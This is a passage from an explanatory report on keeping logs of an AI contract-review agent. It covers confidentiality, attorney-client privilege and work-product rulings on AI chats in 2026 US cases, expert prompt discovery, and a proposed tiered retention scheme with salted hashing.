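The log is cheap to store. If each record takes up 200 kilobytes and four hundred contracts produce ten flags each, the whole log is about 800 megabytes. The records' contents are a bigger concern than their size.

Contracts contain names and sometimes salaries or health information, and employees' messages contain far more. The log also shows how quickly each reviewer works, and Ojewale and colleagues warn against using it as an excuse to monitor staff. They recommend storing hashes and redacted summaries in the main trail and keeping the full text in a separate place that fewer people can open. Bengio and colleagues add that logs are a target for attackers because they collect sensitive inputs in one place.

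Confidentiality duties can apply before the agent produces anything. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports a federal magistrate judge's ruling of 2 December 2026 on a defendant who had let an AI agent read Airbnb's confidential files. The court's protective order required him first to certify in writing that the tool met conditions on deletion, access and security. He argued that he had uploaded nothing, since the files stayed on his own drive, but the judge found that he had violated the order. A firm should check such orders before it gives an agent access or copies passages into a log that it plans to keep for years.

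Some firms may be required to keep records. In *AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026), lawyers conclude that existing record-keeping rules for financial firms apply to AI as to any other technology. An output that serves as evidence of a compliance process may be a record that the firm must keep, while a draft that someone edits and saves elsewhere may not be. The lawyers report that some organisations keep chatbot exchanges for longer in case regulators ask for them, which increases the risk that an opponent in a lawsuit will ask for them too.

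### Privilege and disclosure in the United States

In American litigation, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Two protections may exempt AI logs from these demands: attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the work-product doctrine, which covers material prepared for litigation.

In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) refused both attorney-client privilege and work-product protection for reports that Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, had used Claude to write about his possible defence. Heppner later shared the reports with his lawyers, and agents found about 31 such documents when they searched his home. The judge held that they were not privileged because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect users' exchanges and disclose them to others.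 Heppner had also not used Claude at his lawyers' suggestion. If they had directed him to use it, the judge wrote, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent.

The work-product claim failed because Heppner had prepared the documents on his own initiative and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy. National Law Review's *AI, Privilege, and Work Product* (2026) and NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI functions as an interlocutor* both report that he waived work-product protection by sharing material with the AI tool. The opinion does not hold this, and discusses waiver only for privilege. A support check should catch misgrounded citations like these. The error matters because if typing into an AI tool waived work-product protection, lawyers' own prompts would also be at risk.

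The table shows that other courts have been more protective. It draws mainly on Mondaq's *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* and, for the Texas case, National Law Review's *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats*.

| Case (2026) | Who used the AI tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, federal court, Michigan | A plaintiff without a lawyer | The court protected her AI materials as work product |
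| *Morgan v. V2X*, federal court, Colorado | A plaintiff without a lawyer | The court protected his analysis, but he had to name any tool he used for confidential information |
| *Tate v. Legacy*, Texas Business Court | The head of a company that had lawyers | The court protected most of his chats, but the company had to list the other side's documents he had shared with ChatGPT |
| *Assini v. Hayward*, New York state court | A defendant without a lawyer | The court blocked a demand to OpenAI for his whole account |

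Reed Smith's *Think before you prompt* points out that the prompts and outputs were not directly at issue in *Morgan*, so the case is weaker support than it looks. Lawyers' own prompts seem safer from discovery, because two decisions from northern California treat them as attorney work product, according to Inside Class Actions' *A closer look the discoverability of artificial intelligence prompts* (2026).

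None of these cases concerns routine contract review. When Jansen checked clause 9.2, nobody was preparing for litigation, so the work-product doctrine probably would not cover record 412. Privilege might cover it if the firm ran the agent to advise its client and used a service with strict confidentiality terms. But National Law Review describes the law as unresolved when a represented party uses a business AI tool at its lawyer's direction. These are also American rulings, and a European court would apply its own rules.

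The firm should therefore assume that an opponent may read the log. It should use the "reasons" field to explain why ten business days is too long, and save frank advice about how the client would fare in court for a separate letter.

Keeping no log has risks too. In a Connecticut lawsuit over a Shell fuel terminal, the historian Naomi Oreskes was an expert witness for the Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group. Her team used GPT-4o to select which of the defendants' documents she would read. The foundation said it had handed over all its "search terms" and had no prompts, but her assistant had mentioned prompts in a sworn statement. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the foundation to disclose the prompts because the selection was part of her method, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Prompts Used by Expert Are Subject to Compelled Discovery* (2026). If a diligent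 search found none, the foundation had to sign a statement saying so, and it could face sanctions if the statement proved untrue.

The foundation objected that the order required it to produce material that did not exist, as E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI* reports. A district judge upheld the order in November. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) explains that he treated the prompts as part of the basis for the expert's opinions, and the rules require experts to disclose that basis. No complete record of the prompts exists, and the foundation has until 18 December to comply. The search queries in record 412 had a similar function to the prompts, because they determined which provisions the model could read.

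A log can also help a firm's opponent in court. Marchand and Lawrence (2026) report in *AI Legal Watch* that, in a dispute over the sale of a video-game studio, a Delaware court found the buyer's chief executive's exchanges with a chatbot especially persuasive evidence. A compliance log could hurt a firm in a similar way if it showed that a reviewer approved sixty flags in ten minutes. But a client harmed by those flags would have good reason to want that evidence, and a firm that reads its own log could find the problem before the client does.

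### A proposal for how long to keep records

How much to keep, and for how long, should depend on how a wrong flag could harm someone. The tiers below are a proposal, not a legal standard. Any legal minimum overrides them, including the AI Act's six months for high-risk systems.

| Consequence | Example | What to keep | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts on the result | The agent passes a clause, or a lawyer rejects a flag | Full record for one year, then only hashes, versions, verdict and decision | The contract ends and the time limit for claims has passed |
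| A client relies on the flag | Clause 9.2 | Full record, with removal and swap tests on a sample of flags | The contract ends and the time limit for claims has passed |
| The flag affects a person's credit, job or legal rights | An automatic loan refusal | Full record, with repeat, removal and swap tests within days | The time to challenge the decision has passed and any dispute is over |
| A lawsuit has begun or is likely | Any of these | Everything that exists, with no deletion | The firm's lawyers permit deletion |

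In the first tier, the firm keeps a short entry for years because it may not discover a wrongly passed clause until the supplier has a breach. The entry contains little personal data, and the contract will still be in the archive. In the third tier, the firm should run the tests early because the model may no longer be available when the person complains.

The firm can delete the full text without breaking the hash chain if it keeps names, clauses and outputs in a separate store and puts only their hashes in the chain. However, anyone could recover a short entry, such as a name, from a plain hash by hashing a list of likely names and looking for a match. To prevent this, the firm can add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, then delete that number along with the text.
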